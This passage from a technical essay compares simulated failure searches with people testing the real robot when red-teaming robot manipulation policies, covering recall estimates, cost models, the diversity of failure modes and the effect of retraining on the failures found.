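Failures in service provide another check. For each incident, engineers rebuild the scene in the simulator and run the policy several times. If the policy never fails there, the simulator cannot reproduce the failure. If it fails but the search never ran a similar scenario, the search needs wider limits or more time. If the failure was already on the list of candidates but nobody had tried it on hardware, the team needs to change how it chooses trials. Sorting incidents this way gives separate estimates of e, r and s, which a random sample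 of passes does not.

The share of incidents that the search had flagged is a poor estimate of recall, because developers fix many of the flagged failures before release. Suppose a search leads to 30 confirmed failure modes and the team fixes 28 of them. Users then report the 2 unfixed failure modes and 10 that the search missed. Recall calculated from these reports alone is 2/12, or 17%. Including the fixed failures gives 30/40, or 75%. Even this is probably too high, because users may not have encountered every missed failure yet and won't report all the ones they do.

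Incident logs also over-represent frequent and visible failures. A robot that drops a plate every day will appear in the log long before one that injures somebody once in ten years. The log is therefore useful for estimating the share of everyday failures that the search catches, but it is weak evidence about rare and severe ones.

### Estimating the failures that nobody has found

Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then later catch a second batch and count how many have marks. If most do, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake. A team can apply this method to failure modes by using a simulated search as one catch and people testing the real robot as the other.

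Suppose the simulated search leads to 30 confirmed failure modes. Human testers, working separately, find 20, and 12 of these are also among the search's 30. The search therefore caught 12 of the testers' 20, or 60%. If it caught the same share of all failure modes, its 30 are 60% of the total:

N = (30 × 20) / 12 = 50

The two methods together found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different modes, so about 12 of the estimated 50 remain undiscovered. This estimate is rough because the testers found only 20 modes. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 39% to 78%, which implies a total between 38 and 77 modes. The estimate also depends on how strictly two failures are judged to be the same mode. If stricter matching reduces the overlap from 12 to 10, the estimated total rises to 60 and recall drops to 50%.

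The calculation assumes that the two methods find failures independently. In practice, some failures are easy for both. Suppose there are really 100 failure modes, 20 easy and 80 hard:

| | Easy (20) | Hard (80) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the simulated search | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Found by human testers | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Found by both | 11 | 1 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the team would again estimate 50 failure modes and a recall of 60%, but the true recall is 30%. Most of the overlap comes from the easy failures, which makes it seem that the two methods have found most of the failure modes.

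Estimating the two groups separately removes most of this error. It gives (16 × 14)/11, or about 20 easy modes, and (14 × 6)/1, or 84 hard ones. But the estimate for hard modes depends on a single shared failure. If the overlap had been two, the estimate would have been 42, and with no overlap there would be no estimate. The team would also need a way to tell easy failures from hard ones without using the results, such as how often each failure occurs when somebody repeats the scene.

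The estimated total can also be too high. If testers read the simulated list first and avoid repeating it, or concentrate on things the simulator handles badly, the overlap will be too small. Keeping the list from the testers prevents the first problem. Shared blind spots are harder to avoid, because a simulator that models a new robot and people who test for an afternoon will both miss a failure that appears only after months of wear. When two methods work separately, the failures they both find will usually be the easy ones, so it is safer to treat a capture-recapture estimate of recall as an upper limit.

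## What does a confirmed failure cost, compared with people testing the robot directly?

A team can also look for failures through *physical red-teaming*, in which people try to make the real robot fail. This needs little preparation beyond a working robot, but many attempts reveal nothing. A simulated search should waste fewer hardware trials, but somebody has to build the simulator first.

No published study seems to have compared a simulated search with a team of human testers on the same policy and with the same budget. For now, the comparison has to rely on a cost model, with evidence for only some of its inputs.

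### A cost model

For direct testing, let t be the cost of one trial and h the share of trials that reveal a failure. Then

cost per failure = t / h

For a simulated search, let

- S be the fixed cost of building the simulator,
- n be the number of candidates the team tries on hardware,
- c be the search cost per candidate,
- k be the cost of staging and running one candidate on the robot,
- p be the precision.

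Then

cost per confirmed failure = (S/n + c + k) / p

In an invented example, a human trial costs $100 and one trial in ten reveals a failure, so each failure found by direct testing costs $100 / 0.10, or $1,000. For the simulated search, the simulator costs $40,000, the search costs $5 per candidate, staging and running a candidate on the robot costs $150, and half the candidates are confirmed (50% precision). If the team tries 50 candidates, the simulator adds $800 per candidate, and a confirmed failure costs (800 + 5 + 150) / 0.50, or $1,910. With 200 candidates, the simulator adds only $200 per candidate, and a confirmed failure costs $710.

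Setting the two costs equal gives the break-even point:

n = S / (p × t/h − c − k)

Here that is 40,000 / (500 − 155), or about 116 candidates, of which about 58 would be confirmed. Most of the published studies have tried far fewer candidates on hardware.

The count n includes every candidate tried over the simulator's life. If the team tries 50 candidates after each of ten policy updates, n is 500 and a confirmed failure costs $470. Spending $2,000 on maintenance at each update would raise this cost to $550. A team that already trains its policy in a suitable simulator can set S close to zero and pay about $310 per confirmed failure from the start.

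### Precision matters relative to the human hit rate

The break-even point depends on p and h only through their ratio, so doubling the precision has the same effect as halving the human hit rate. The table shows how many candidates the team must try before simulation becomes cheaper, with the other prices unchanged.

| | Human hit rate 5% | Human hit rate 10% | Human hit rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
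| **Precision 25%** | 116 | 422 | never |
| **Precision 50%** | 48 | 116 | 422 |
| **Precision 100%** | 22 | 48 | 116 |

If p/h is below 1.55, simulation never becomes cheaper, because searching for and staging a candidate costs more than the human trials it replaces.

The hit rate is likely to vary more than precision does. Precision can at most double from 50%, whereas the hit rate could be one in two for a poor policy and one in a thousand for a good one. Many current policies are poor. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026) compared seven policies on 12 tasks on a farm of cheap arms, and the best one succeeded cleanly in only 47.6% of trials. In Hickok's runs, the real robot failed 65% of the time. If any failure counted, people testing that robot would have a hit rate of 65% without deliberately looking for failures, and p/h could not exceed 1.54. At the prices in the example, even a simulator with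 perfect precision would never pay for itself.

As the policy improves, precision falls, but the human hit rate may fall faster. In the earlier example, the policy's real failure rate fell from 20% to 2%, and precision fell from 75% to about 20%. People choosing scenarios at random would have a hit rate equal to the real failure rate, so p/h rises from under 4 to nearly 10, and the break-even point drops from 182 candidates to 49. Skilled testers will do better than random choice, so simulation's real advantage is smaller, but it should still be greater for a good policy than for a poor one.

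### Count the same thing on both sides

A comparison is unfair if only one side has to repeat its failures. In the example, testers would get their 10% hit rate even in ordinary scenes if the robot had a nominal failure rate of 10%.

Suppose both teams must run a scene ten times to confirm a failure, and the nine repeats cost $50 each. The testers repeat only the scenes in which the robot failed, so their average cost per trial rises from $100 to $145. If half of those failures are confirmed, each confirmed failure costs $145 / 0.05, or $2,900. The simulation team has to repeat all of its candidates, which raises its cost per confirmed failure at 200 candidates from $710 to $1,610.

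Several failures can belong to the same failure mode, so counting modes instead of failures can reverse the result. Under the simpler rule, the team that tries 200 candidates spends $71,000 and confirms 100 failures, at $710 each. For the same money, human testers could run 710 trials and see 71 failures, at $1,000 each. But if the team's failures belong to 20 modes and the testers' failures belong to 30, the team spends $3,550 per mode and the testers spend about $2,370.

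The average cost also doesn't show how quickly each method is running out of new failure modes to find. If the last 100 human trials cost $10,000 and found two new modes, the next one will probably cost at least $5,000, even if the first ten cost $500 each. A team deciding where to spend its next $10,000 should compare the methods by their recent cost per new mode.

*Physical AI* recommends similar rules for the cost of a successful robot task. The cost should include failed attempts and a share of the learning costs, and the report should state which costs it covers. *Physical AI* also notes that energy per success is undefined if no attempt succeeds. Likewise, a campaign that finds no failures has no defined cost per failure, so a report should always give the total cost and the number of failures found.

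### What a hardware trial costs

A routine trial with an arm takes roughly one to three minutes of somebody's time:

- At a standard test station described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboDojo*, an evaluator restores each scene by matching the camera view to an image of the intended layout. A round of 180 trials took 202 minutes including resets, according to *RoboDojo*, or 67 seconds per trial.
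- Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Rollout to Reset*, put manual resetting at 53 seconds per episode, or 88 minutes of operator time for 100 episodes of longer tasks.
- Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, report that an evaluation of OpenVLA, an earlier VLA, needed more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of labour at three institutions. That is about 2.4 minutes per trial.

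One person can also watch several robots. On the arm farm, one operator looked after three stations and spent about 10 seconds per trial on resetting and scoring, a retrospective estimate that excludes time spent watching. But careful scoring adds labour. Chen and colleagues have three people score every recording without knowing which policy produced it, and this scoring could easily take longer than the trial.

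The price of small robot arms has fallen so far that equipment adds little to the cost of testing. Hickok puts the parts for an SO-101 arm at $120 to $150, compared with about $4,900 for one arm of ALOHA, an older research robot. On the farm, a complete station with cameras cost $359 with one arm and $477 with two. Each station ran 840 trials, so the equipment would have cost about 50 cents per trial even if the stations were never used again.

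Breakage matters more for expensive robots. If one failure in a thousand does $50,000 of damage to a humanoid, each failure costs an average of $50 in repairs. This average is the same whether a person or a simulator proposed the test, as long as damage occurs only when the robot fails. A simulated warning has some extra value because the crew can add padding or reduce the robot's speed before the first trial.

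These times mostly come from robots repeating familiar tasks. A red-teamer has to think of a new scene and find the objects for it, so five minutes per trial is a more reasonable guess. At $60 an hour, five minutes costs $5, while the 2.8 person-hours per run in the pedestrian tests cost $168. The $100 in the example is therefore too high for this kind of red-teaming and may be too low for vehicles.

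### What a simulator costs

Computing for simulated searches is cheap. In *Closed-Loop Physics-Based Manipulation Evaluation at a Commodity Price*, Kshirsagar and Rypkema (2026) ran a two-armed robot simulation on rented graphics processors. A batch of 200 runs took 38 minutes and cost $3.49, or less than 2 cents per run. At the same hourly price, Goel and colleagues' longest search for bad object shapes would cost about $3 for up to 12,800 runs. The SaFUZZ drone search was much slower, taking 248 hours for four confirmed failures, but its computing would still cost only about $50 per confirmed failure.

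Labour is the expensive part. Kshirsagar and Rypkema had trouble with a missing graphics file, a script that looked for software in the wrong place, and model files that changed format between training and testing. They also found that five of their 200 scenarios counted as successes before the policy had done anything, because the box started above its goal. They removed those scenarios and checked every claimed success by watching the recording. The candidates from a search for failures need the same kind of check, which the $3.49 doesn't include.

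Estimates of the time needed to build the simulated scene range from minutes to months. Majumdar and colleagues warn that an accurate simulator for a camera-based policy in a new environment can take months of work. At $60 an hour, the $40,000 in the example would pay for about four months of work. Jain, Zhang and colleagues' *POLARIS* turns a short video of a room into a simulated scene in less than an hour, including less than 20 minutes of human effort. A person films the room and the robot, software reconstructs both, a separate model generates the objects from photographs, and the user arranges them and writes the success rule. The robot scan can be reused in other scenes.

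The low-effort scene is built without some of the work that makes individual failures believable. Jain and colleagues use default contact settings and, unless the user enters an object's mass, estimate it from a standard density. Even careful tuning can miss an error in mass. Hickok adjusted the appearance and physical properties of about 60 simulated objects to match the real ones, but the simulated plastic bin was still far too heavy.

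The fixed effort also includes validating the simulator. Jain and colleagues compared theirs with 600 real trials, which would take about 11 hours at RoboDojo's pace. They also briefly retrain the policies on simulated data, because this makes the simulated rankings match the real ones better. That is reasonable for ranking, but in a search for failures, the simulated policy is then slightly different from the one on the robot, so a candidate failure may not reproduce on hardware because of the retraining.

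*R2S-Eval* (Wang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) used even more real data. Operators recorded 3,525 demonstrations by remote control for seven tasks, and the team replayed them in a calibrated simulator to produce training data for the simulated versions of its policies. If each demonstration took a minute, recording them all would take almost 59 hours. Not all of that time should count towards the simulator if a team needs the same demonstrations to train its real policy.

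*SUN* (2026) publishes a break-even calculation of the same form, although it compares ways of collecting successful demonstrations. Its automatic system first trains a controller, at an average cost of $6.95, and then produces demonstrations in simulation almost for free. Human operators have no such fixed cost but take longer over each demonstration. The automatic system became cheaper after 16 to 57 demonstrations, depending on the task. *SUN* prices human time at only $7.25 an hour. At four times that wage, the system would break even after about a quarter as many demonstrations.

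### The example with more realistic prices

The next table uses $60 an hour for labour and keeps the assumed hit rate of 10% and precision of 50%. For the arm, it uses $1 for the search and eight minutes to stage and run a candidate, because matching a particular layout takes longer than improvising one. For the car, the search costs $5 and a staged candidate takes as long as a human trial.

| | Small arm, hand-built simulator | Small arm, scanned scene | Car on a test track |
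|---|---|---|---|
| Human trial | $5 | $5 | $168 |
| Cost per failure, human testing | $50 | $50 | $1,680 |
| Simulator | $40,000 | $20 | $40,000 |
| Search, staging and trial, per candidate | $9 | $9 | $173 |
| Candidates needed to break even | 2,500 | 2 | 60 |

For a small arm, human testing is so cheap that a simulator built by hand for this purpose would pay for itself only after 2,500 candidates. The scanned scene breaks even almost at once, but its $20 covers only adding a scene to a system that already works. If setting up the software, scanning the robot and validating the results took two weeks, the scanned scene would cost about $4,800 and break even after about 300 candidates. It would never break even if its precision were below 18%, which is possible for a quick scan with guessed masses and friction.

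The car's simulator breaks even after about 60 candidates because each test run by people requires a whole crew. The same should be true of other robots whose tests need a large crew or a special site.

A team with a small robot arm and a policy that still fails in half of its ordinary trials should therefore start by having people test the robot directly. A simulator is easier to justify when testers go days without seeing a new failure, or when the team already has one for training.

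### Cheaper ways to test directly

Cheaper hardware trials reduce the cost per failure for both methods, but they reduce it more for direct testing because simulation still has its fixed cost. If the cost of a human trial and the cost of staging a candidate both fall by half in the original example, direct testing costs $500 per failure. Simulation costs $560 at 200 candidates, so it is no longer cheaper.

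Automated test stations have already removed most of the human labour from testing some tasks. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues trained one model to judge whether a robot arm had succeeded and another to reset the scene. Their station ran about 850 trials of opening and closing a drawer in 24 hours and needed human help three times. They estimate that a day of testing takes about three minutes of human work, compared with 16 hours by hand. Setting up a new task took one to three hours of human work. The motors overheated after about eight hours of continuous use and the results began to drift, so the station now pauses for 20 minutes every six hours.

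These stations are better suited to repeating a scene than to finding a new one. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues' system cannot vary the lighting, the camera angle or the surrounding objects. Jiang and colleagues' system is more flexible and can plan how to clean up after a multi-step task. It cut operator time for 100 episodes from 88 minutes to 24, although each episode took more than twice as long. But it restores only relations such as "the lemon is on the plate" and lets exact positions vary, so it could not reliably repeat a candidate failure that depends on a cup being two centimetres further left.

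Automatic scoring can hide failures as well. Zhou, Atreya and colleagues closely checked 50 automated trials and found three in which the station mistakenly recorded a success and then failed to reset the scene. Three such errors hardly matter for a policy that fails half the time, but they could conceal most of the failures of a policy that fails in only five of 50 trials. A team could still use such a station to measure the nominal failure rate, and have a person check the recordings of the trials that matter.

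Choosing better tests reduces the number of trials needed to find each failure, without automating anything. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) notes that researchers comparing manipulation policies typically use only 20 to 30 real trials. With 25 trials, a failure that occurs 2% of the time has only a 40% chance of appearing. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses the results so far to choose the next camera position, table height or object position, within a budget of 100 real trials. It does this to estimate performance across those conditions, but a team could use the same approach to look for failures. If that raised the share of trials that reveal a failure from 10% to 20%, the team would need half as many trials per failure.

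Shared networks spread the testing over more people and places. *RoboArena* (2025) has evaluators compare policies in a wider range of environments than a conventional evaluation, which the paper describes as 17 tasks and 44 episodes per policy. Jiang and colleagues point out that sharing the work increases the number of trials without reducing the resources each one takes. For red-teaming, the main benefit would be variety, since a single laboratory has a limited range of objects to test on, such as drawers.

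### Little evidence on how well people find failures

The human hit rate is the least certain input. In 2025, Majumdar and colleagues described red-teaming as still new in robotics.

The closest published work on robots is *Human-Robot Red Teaming for Safety-Aware Reasoning* (2025), in which people and a robot explore possible hazards together. This is meant to improve the robot's reasoning about safety, for example so that it abandons a task when an astronaut enters its workspace. The paper leaves recruiting independent experts to future work, so it provides no usable estimate of how many physical failures a group of outsiders would find in a day.

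Majumdar and colleagues tested twelve changed conditions on hardware, using about 500 trials. At OpenVLA's average of 2.4 minutes per trial, these would take roughly 20 hours, plus time to change the lights and the table. If the team only wanted to know about those twelve conditions, testing them directly would be much quicker than spending months on a simulator. However, they chose the conditions to check a prediction method, not to find as many failures as possible.

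### Failures that only one side is likely to find

People can test the robot with objects that nobody has modelled. A tester can try a wet sponge, a drawer with a soft-close damper or a transparent cup in the time it takes to fetch one. People can also notice problems other than violations of the safety property that the team specified, which are all that a scenario search flags. For example, a tester may see that the arm hesitates whenever a hand comes near and follow that up in the next trial.

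Simulation has the advantage when failures depend on unusual combinations of properties. Ten properties with three settings each give 59,049 combinations. At five minutes each, a person would need about 4,900 hours, or more than two working years, to try them all on the robot. At the price Kshirsagar and Rypkema paid, simulating each combination once would cost about $1,030. But most failures may involve only one or two properties, and good testers can find those without trying every combination.

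A team can also rerun an old list of failures in simulation after every policy update for a few dollars, while human testers have to rebuild every scene. The rerun quickly shows which failures still occur in the simulator. The others may still occur on the real robot, so the team has to stage some of them again there.

Some tests, such as whether a robot will swing a knife towards a person, are too dangerous for people to try first. A simulated search can explore such events, and testers can then stage a safer version with a dummy. The cost per confirmed failure is a poor way to judge this use of simulation, because testing with people is not an acceptable substitute, however little it costs.

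### How to run a fair comparison

A fair study would give both sides the same policy, the same total budget and the same rule for confirming a failure:

1. The organisers freeze the policy and robot, and agree on a set of allowed scenes. Human testers may also use objects outside that set, but the organisers count those failures separately.
2. Each side gets the same amount of money. The simulation team pays for building and validating the simulator, computing, staging and repairs. The organisers also publish the result without the construction cost, for readers who already have a simulator.
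3. The two sides work separately and do not see each other's findings.
4. Referees rerun every claimed failure, mix in ordinary scenes during the same session, and apply one confirmation rule. They do not know which side proposed each scene.
5. The referees sort the confirmed failures into failure modes before they learn who found them.
6. The organisers report how many modes each side found alone and how many both found, along with the running total against money spent.

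The running total matters because the people testing the robot directly will probably lead at first, while the other team is still building its simulator. If the lines cross, they do so at a measured break-even point. The overlap shows whether paying for both approaches finds more failures than paying for one, and gives the rough estimate of recall described earlier.

A third group should test the robot on scenes drawn at random from the allowed set. If the human testers find no more failures than this group, their hit rate reflects the weakness of the robot's policy rather than their skill. If the simulated search finds no more failures than this group, the team could have saved the cost of the simulator.

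One team on each side would not be enough. In the earlier capture-recapture example, the search found 18 failure modes that the testers missed, and the testers found 8 that the search missed. If both sides were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in 13. Testers also differ in skill, and so do the engineers who build simulators. Three teams per side with 100 hours each would take 600 hours, or $36,000 at $60 an hour, not including the referees' pay. A group of laboratories could manage this with a cheap arm, given that evaluating OpenVLA alone took more than 100 hours.

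## Is the number of confirmed failures the right thing to maximise?

If a team scores a search by how many of its failures are confirmed on hardware, the search will tend to produce the failures that are easiest to confirm.

| | Search A | Search B |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed failures | 18 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Precision | 90% | 40% |
| Distinct failure modes | 2 | 6 |

Search A has higher precision, but for the same number of hardware trials, search B gives an engineer who has to repair the policy six problems to work on, compared with two from A.

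### How a search drifts towards blunt failures

The surest way to raise precision is to propose scenes in which the robot has almost no chance of succeeding. If the cup is at the very edge of the arm's reach, or the room is nearly dark, the policy will fail in every simulated attempt and almost certainly on the robot too, even if the simulator is crude. Such scenes meet any threshold for confirmation. They are also quick to stage, since moving a cup takes seconds while printing a new plug takes hours. But they teach the team very little, because nobody expected the robot to succeed in them.

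A team can select for blunt failures by hand, even if nobody programmed the search to favour them. It does this when it runs a search every month, keeps the settings that produced many confirmed failures and drops the rest.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, show in simulation that blunt failures are easy to produce. They varied 25 scene settings, including object positions, the camera, the light and the colour of the table. When they drew the settings from anywhere in the allowed range, without any search, one policy (π0-FAST) failed so consistently that none of about 800 scenes produced both successes and failures. They tried none of these scenes on a robot, but a scene in which the policy fails every simulated attempt is probably more likely to be confirmed than one in which it fails half the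 time.

An optimiser that maximised only the failure rate found hundreds of scenes in which the policy sometimes failed, but they clustered around a few configurations, much like the 18 confirmed failures of search A.

### Diversity, severity and likelihood

Yield, as defined earlier, already removes repeats, so it gives search A a score of 2 and search B a score of 6. Zhao and colleagues build a similar rule into the search itself. Their method, Q-DEG, works as follows:

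1. The policy attempts each proposed scene four times, which gives a failure rate.
2. Q-DEG records the policy's internal activity at the start of each attempt and reduces it to two numbers. These place the scene in one cell of a 100 × 100 grid.
3. Each cell counts only the highest failure rate found in it, and the search tries to maximise the total over all cells.

Fifty variants of one scene that fall in the same cell add no more than the worst failure among them. If all four attempts fail, Q-DEG sets the failure rate to zero, which removes the reward for impossible scenes.

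Both rules involve a judgement. The grid treats two scenes as different if the policy's initial internal activity differs between them, although the robot may then drop the object for the same reason in both. The grid's two numbers capture only about half of the variation in that activity. The rule against impossible scenes can remove important findings, since a robot with a true failure rate of 95% in a scene has an 81% chance of failing all four trials. The rule makes sense for Q-DEG, which needs at least one success in each scene to use as training material, but a tester would want to know about an ordinary household object that the robot fails to handle 95% of the time.

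The rule probably lowers precision as well, because the scenes that survive it failed in only one, two or three of four simulated attempts.

Counting modes also treats a dropped sponge and a crushed finger as equal. A team can correct this by weighting each mode by severity, but the result then depends on the weights. Suppose one of search A's two modes traps a person's finger, while A's other mode and all six of B's misplace an object. If a misplaced object counts as 1 and a trapped finger as w, A scores 1 + w and B scores 6. A scores higher if w is more than 5, and few people would dispute that a trapped finger is more than five times as bad as a misplaced object.

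Accounting for how likely each failure is in use can reverse the ranking again. If the finger scene arises only a hundredth as often as the others, A scores 1 + w/100 and comes out ahead only if w is more than 500. Hardware trials cannot determine whether a trapped finger is 500 times as bad as a misplaced cup. The factor of a hundred is an empirical quantity, but it is usually uncertain. Dawson and colleagues' search for the model car favours conditions that are common in ordinary use, so it needs estimates of how often they occur. Such estimates are least reliable for the rare conditions that a search is supposed to explore, and the frequencies differ between a laboratory and a kitchen.

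Weighting failures also creates new ways to inflate the score. If failures involving knives carry a large weight, a search will return scenes full of knives. A team should therefore fix its weights before the search starts. It should also publish the severity and estimated frequency of each failure mode beside the unweighted list, so that readers who disagree with the weights can recalculate the score.

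### Findings that improve the policy

Many developers search for failures to train a better policy, and they may not need to confirm those failures on hardware. A simulated failure shows where the policy might need more training. If retraining on that failure improves the real robot, finding it was useful even if no one reproduced it.

Majumdar and colleagues chose to collect new demonstrations in the three conditions where RoboART, their method based on edited photographs, predicted the worst performance: blue light, a blue table background and a changed table height. They spent about an hour per condition recording about 100 real demonstrations, then retrained the policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new. Real success rates rose by a factor of 2 to 7 in those three conditions, and by a factor of 2 to 5 in other lighting and background colours for which they had collected no new demonstrations.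 Performance in normal conditions also improved.

These multiples depend heavily on the starting success rate. A rate of 10%, roughly the policy's rate at the changed table height, can rise sevenfold, but a rate of 50% can at most double. The multiples also compare the retrained policy with the policy before retraining. A fairer comparison would be with a policy retrained on three hours of demonstrations from randomly chosen conditions, because extra data often helps wherever it comes from.

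Some evidence suggests that the worst conditions are not always the best place to collect data. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, recording extra demonstrations at the lowest-scoring settings was no better than recording them at other settings, and scores at some settings fell even though the policy had received more training data. A low score can mean that the policy has had too little training at that setting or that the setting is simply hard, and the score alone does not distinguish the two.

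Goel and colleagues retrained their plug-insertion policy entirely in simulation, on one deformed plug at a time together with the normal plug, and then tested the new policies on the real arm:

| | Real success before | Real success after | Normal plug afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug A | 22.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Plug B | 55% | 82.5% | 95% |

With 40 trials before and after, a gain as large as plug B's would arise by chance less than one time in 50. The results with the normal plug are close to the original 90%, so the repair apparently did no harm there. But each policy had trained in simulation on the same bent shape it was tested on, so the table is not evidence that either policy handles bent plugs better in general.

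Zhao and colleagues compared retraining the policy on scenes from Q-DEG, from random variation around the normal layout, and from the optimiser that sought only failures. For each method, they took the scenes in which the policy both succeeded and failed, kept the shortest successful attempt at each, and trained the policy to imitate these attempts. The table gives the average simulated success rate over four sets of tests: the ordinary tasks and a set of held-out scenes from each method.

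| Source of the extra training scenes | π0-FAST | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 52% | 61% | 67% |
| Random variation | 49% | 70% | 69% |
| Failure-only search | 46% | 65% | 79% |
| Q-DEG | 56% | 79% | 81% |

One of the four sets came from Q-DEG itself, which might favour it. But Q-DEG also did better than the failure-only search on the two sets that neither method had produced, by 3 to 9 percentage points depending on the policy. So for training, variety seems to matter more than the number of failures.

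Retraining on poor findings can make a model worse at ordinary tasks. π0-FAST's success rate on these tasks was 97% before retraining. It was 69% after retraining on random variations, 83% after retraining on findings from the failure-only search, and 90% after retraining on findings from Q-DEG.

For the hardware test, Zhao and colleagues built simulated copies of two tasks in which a Kinova arm has to reach the correct bowl. They gave the original policy and the three retrained ones 20 real trials each per task, and report that the Q-DEG policy did best. The other policies often moved the gripper to the same wrong place, such as an empty part of the table. The test was fairly easy, since a trial counted as a success once the gripper was around the rim of the right bowl. It was also small. With 20 trials, a rise from 10 successes to 16, for example, would happen by chance about one time in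 ten. The team describes no hardware trial of a scene that the search had found, so Q-DEG apparently improved a real robot's performance without any of the failures it found being confirmed on hardware.

### A better policy does not confirm the finding

If retraining on a simulated failure improves the real robot, that does not prove the failure would occur on hardware. Suppose the simulator makes plugs too slippery, and the simulated robot drops one that the real robot would hold. Retraining teaches the policy to grip more firmly, which then helps the real robot with other objects.

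Extra training can also help for reasons unrelated to the search. *Red Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* reports simulated tests of a search for instructions that describe the task correctly but make the policy fail. With its original instructions, π0.5 had an average success rate of 76.8% over four sets of instructions. Retraining on wordings from this search raised the average to 82.3%, compared with 82.4% for wordings from a rival search and 82.6% for plain rewordings. π0.5's improvement therefore doesn't show whether the searches had found anything special. The results differed for other policies. Retraining on plain rewordings lowered OpenVLA-OFT's average from 76.9% to 55.8%, while retraining on wordings from either search raised it.

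Nor does a failed repair show that the finding was false, because the scene may just be hard to learn.

A team that wants to know whether a finding is real has to try it on the robot with the original policy. Goel and colleagues did this, and the 22.5% before retraining is stronger confirmation of plug A than the 90% afterwards. A team that retrains first should at least keep a copy of the old policy. To find out whether confirmation matters for training, researchers could retrain one copy of a policy on confirmed failures and another on the same number of unreproduced findings, then compare them in new real scenes. None of these studies made this comparison.

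### Estimating the success rate instead

Simulation has a rival use, which is to estimate how often the robot will succeed in ordinary conditions. SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, draws scenarios at random and corrects the simulated average with paired trials, as described earlier. In its simplest form:

estimated real success rate = (1/N) Σ f(x_j) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i))

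where

- f(x) is the simulated result in scenario x, with 1 for success and 0 for failure,
- y_i is the real result in paired scenario i,
- N is the number of scenarios run only in simulation,
- n is the number of paired scenarios.

The first term is the simulated average. The second is the average difference between the real and simulated results.

Suppose a policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated scenarios. The team runs 50 more in both settings:

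| | Succeeds on the robot | Fails on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds in simulation** | 32 | 9 |
| **Fails in simulation** | 1 | 8 |

The policy succeeds in 41 of these 50 scenarios in simulation (82%) and 33 on the robot (66%), so the correction is −16 percentage points. The estimate is 80% − 16 points, or 64%, with a margin of about 12 points either way. The 50 real trials alone would give 66% with a margin of about 13 points. Without simulation, the team would need about 62 real trials to get the 12-point margin, so it has saved 12 trials, or 19%.

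The published savings are similar. SureSim saved more than 25% of hardware trials for a policy trained to pick up a tomato and tested on about 120 other objects, where paired simulation and hardware results had a correlation of 0.72. It saved just over 20% for a version of π0 that put objects in a box from four starting positions, where the correlation was 0.59. SureSim also scores partial success and averages each simulated result over many slightly different placements, which makes the pairs agree better than single runs would.

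When the researchers left out the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The simulator had correctly shown that this position was the hardest, but it gave no useful information about which objects would fail in the other three.

This helps to explain why a simulator can be good at estimating an average and poor at finding rare failures. In the invented example, the simulator missed 9 of the 17 real failures in the paired scenarios, but the estimate is still unbiased because the correction needs only the average error. A search, however, depends on the simulator being right about particular scenes, and the SureSim paper calls predicting the real outcome of a specific starting condition "extremely challenging".

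Rare failures also hardly affect the average. If a policy fails dangerously in one ordinary scenario in 1,000, missing every such failure in simulation shifts the estimate by only 0.1 percentage points. Sixty random pairs would probably not reveal the problem, since there is a 94% chance that none includes such a failure.

Estimation is harder to game than a count of confirmed failures because the team draws the scenarios at random, though the team can still choose an easy set to draw from. The method also evaluates only one policy at a time. *Beyond Binary Success* notes that existing methods that combine hardware and simulation this rigorously don't address comparisons between policies, so they don't directly show whether a retrained policy is better than the old one.

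### Dividing the hardware trials

A team with a fixed number of hardware trials has to divide them among candidate failures that will probably be confirmed, candidates whose outcome is uncertain, and randomly chosen cases that the robot passed in simulation.

| Hardware trial | What the team learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Likely failure | A real problem to fix, and how severe it is on the robot | The result is seldom a surprise, and repeats add little |
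| Uncertain candidate | Whether to trust the simulator for this kind of scene | Many trials produce no failure to fix |
| Random simulated pass | How many failures the simulator misses | Most trials succeed |

The invented search from earlier can show the trade-off. Of its 1,000 scenarios, 40 were candidates and 960 were passes. Suppose 20 of the candidates are likely failures, 90% of which are real, and the other 20 are uncertain, 30% of which are real. As before, 4% of the passes fail on the robot. The team can run only 40 trials.

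| Likely failures | Uncertain candidates | Simulated passes | Real failures expected | Chance of finding a missed failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 24.0 | 0% |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 21.4 | 34% |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 12.8 | 56% |

A team that maximises confirmed failures will choose the first plan and learn nothing about what the simulator misses. The second plan gives up fewer than three expected failures for a one-in-three chance of finding one that the simulator missed. The third plan gives up more, but this matters less if the likely failures resemble search A's. If all 20 likely failures belong to two modes, ten trials will probably find both, and ten more would mostly confirm the same modes again.

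Choosing uncertain settings can make trials more informative. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* picks each new setting by how much its result should reduce a statistical model's uncertainty. The researchers first ran 2,331 real trials covering every reachable combination of settings for three tasks. They then used the recorded results to compare ways of choosing 100 trials per task. The active method typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to predict scores across all the settings as accurately as random testing did with all 100. Random testing was a strong competitor, though, and the active method began with 30 random trials. The study measured the accuracy of the predicted scores and did not count the failure modes each method found.

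No published rule gives the best way to divide the real trials. The SureSim paper suggests concentrating them where simulation and reality differ most, but leaves this to future work. One reasonable approach is to try one or two candidates from each likely failure mode, starting with the most severe, and to move on once a mode is confirmed. An uncertain candidate is worth a trial when the result would affect a decision, such as whether to repair the simulator's friction model before the next search.

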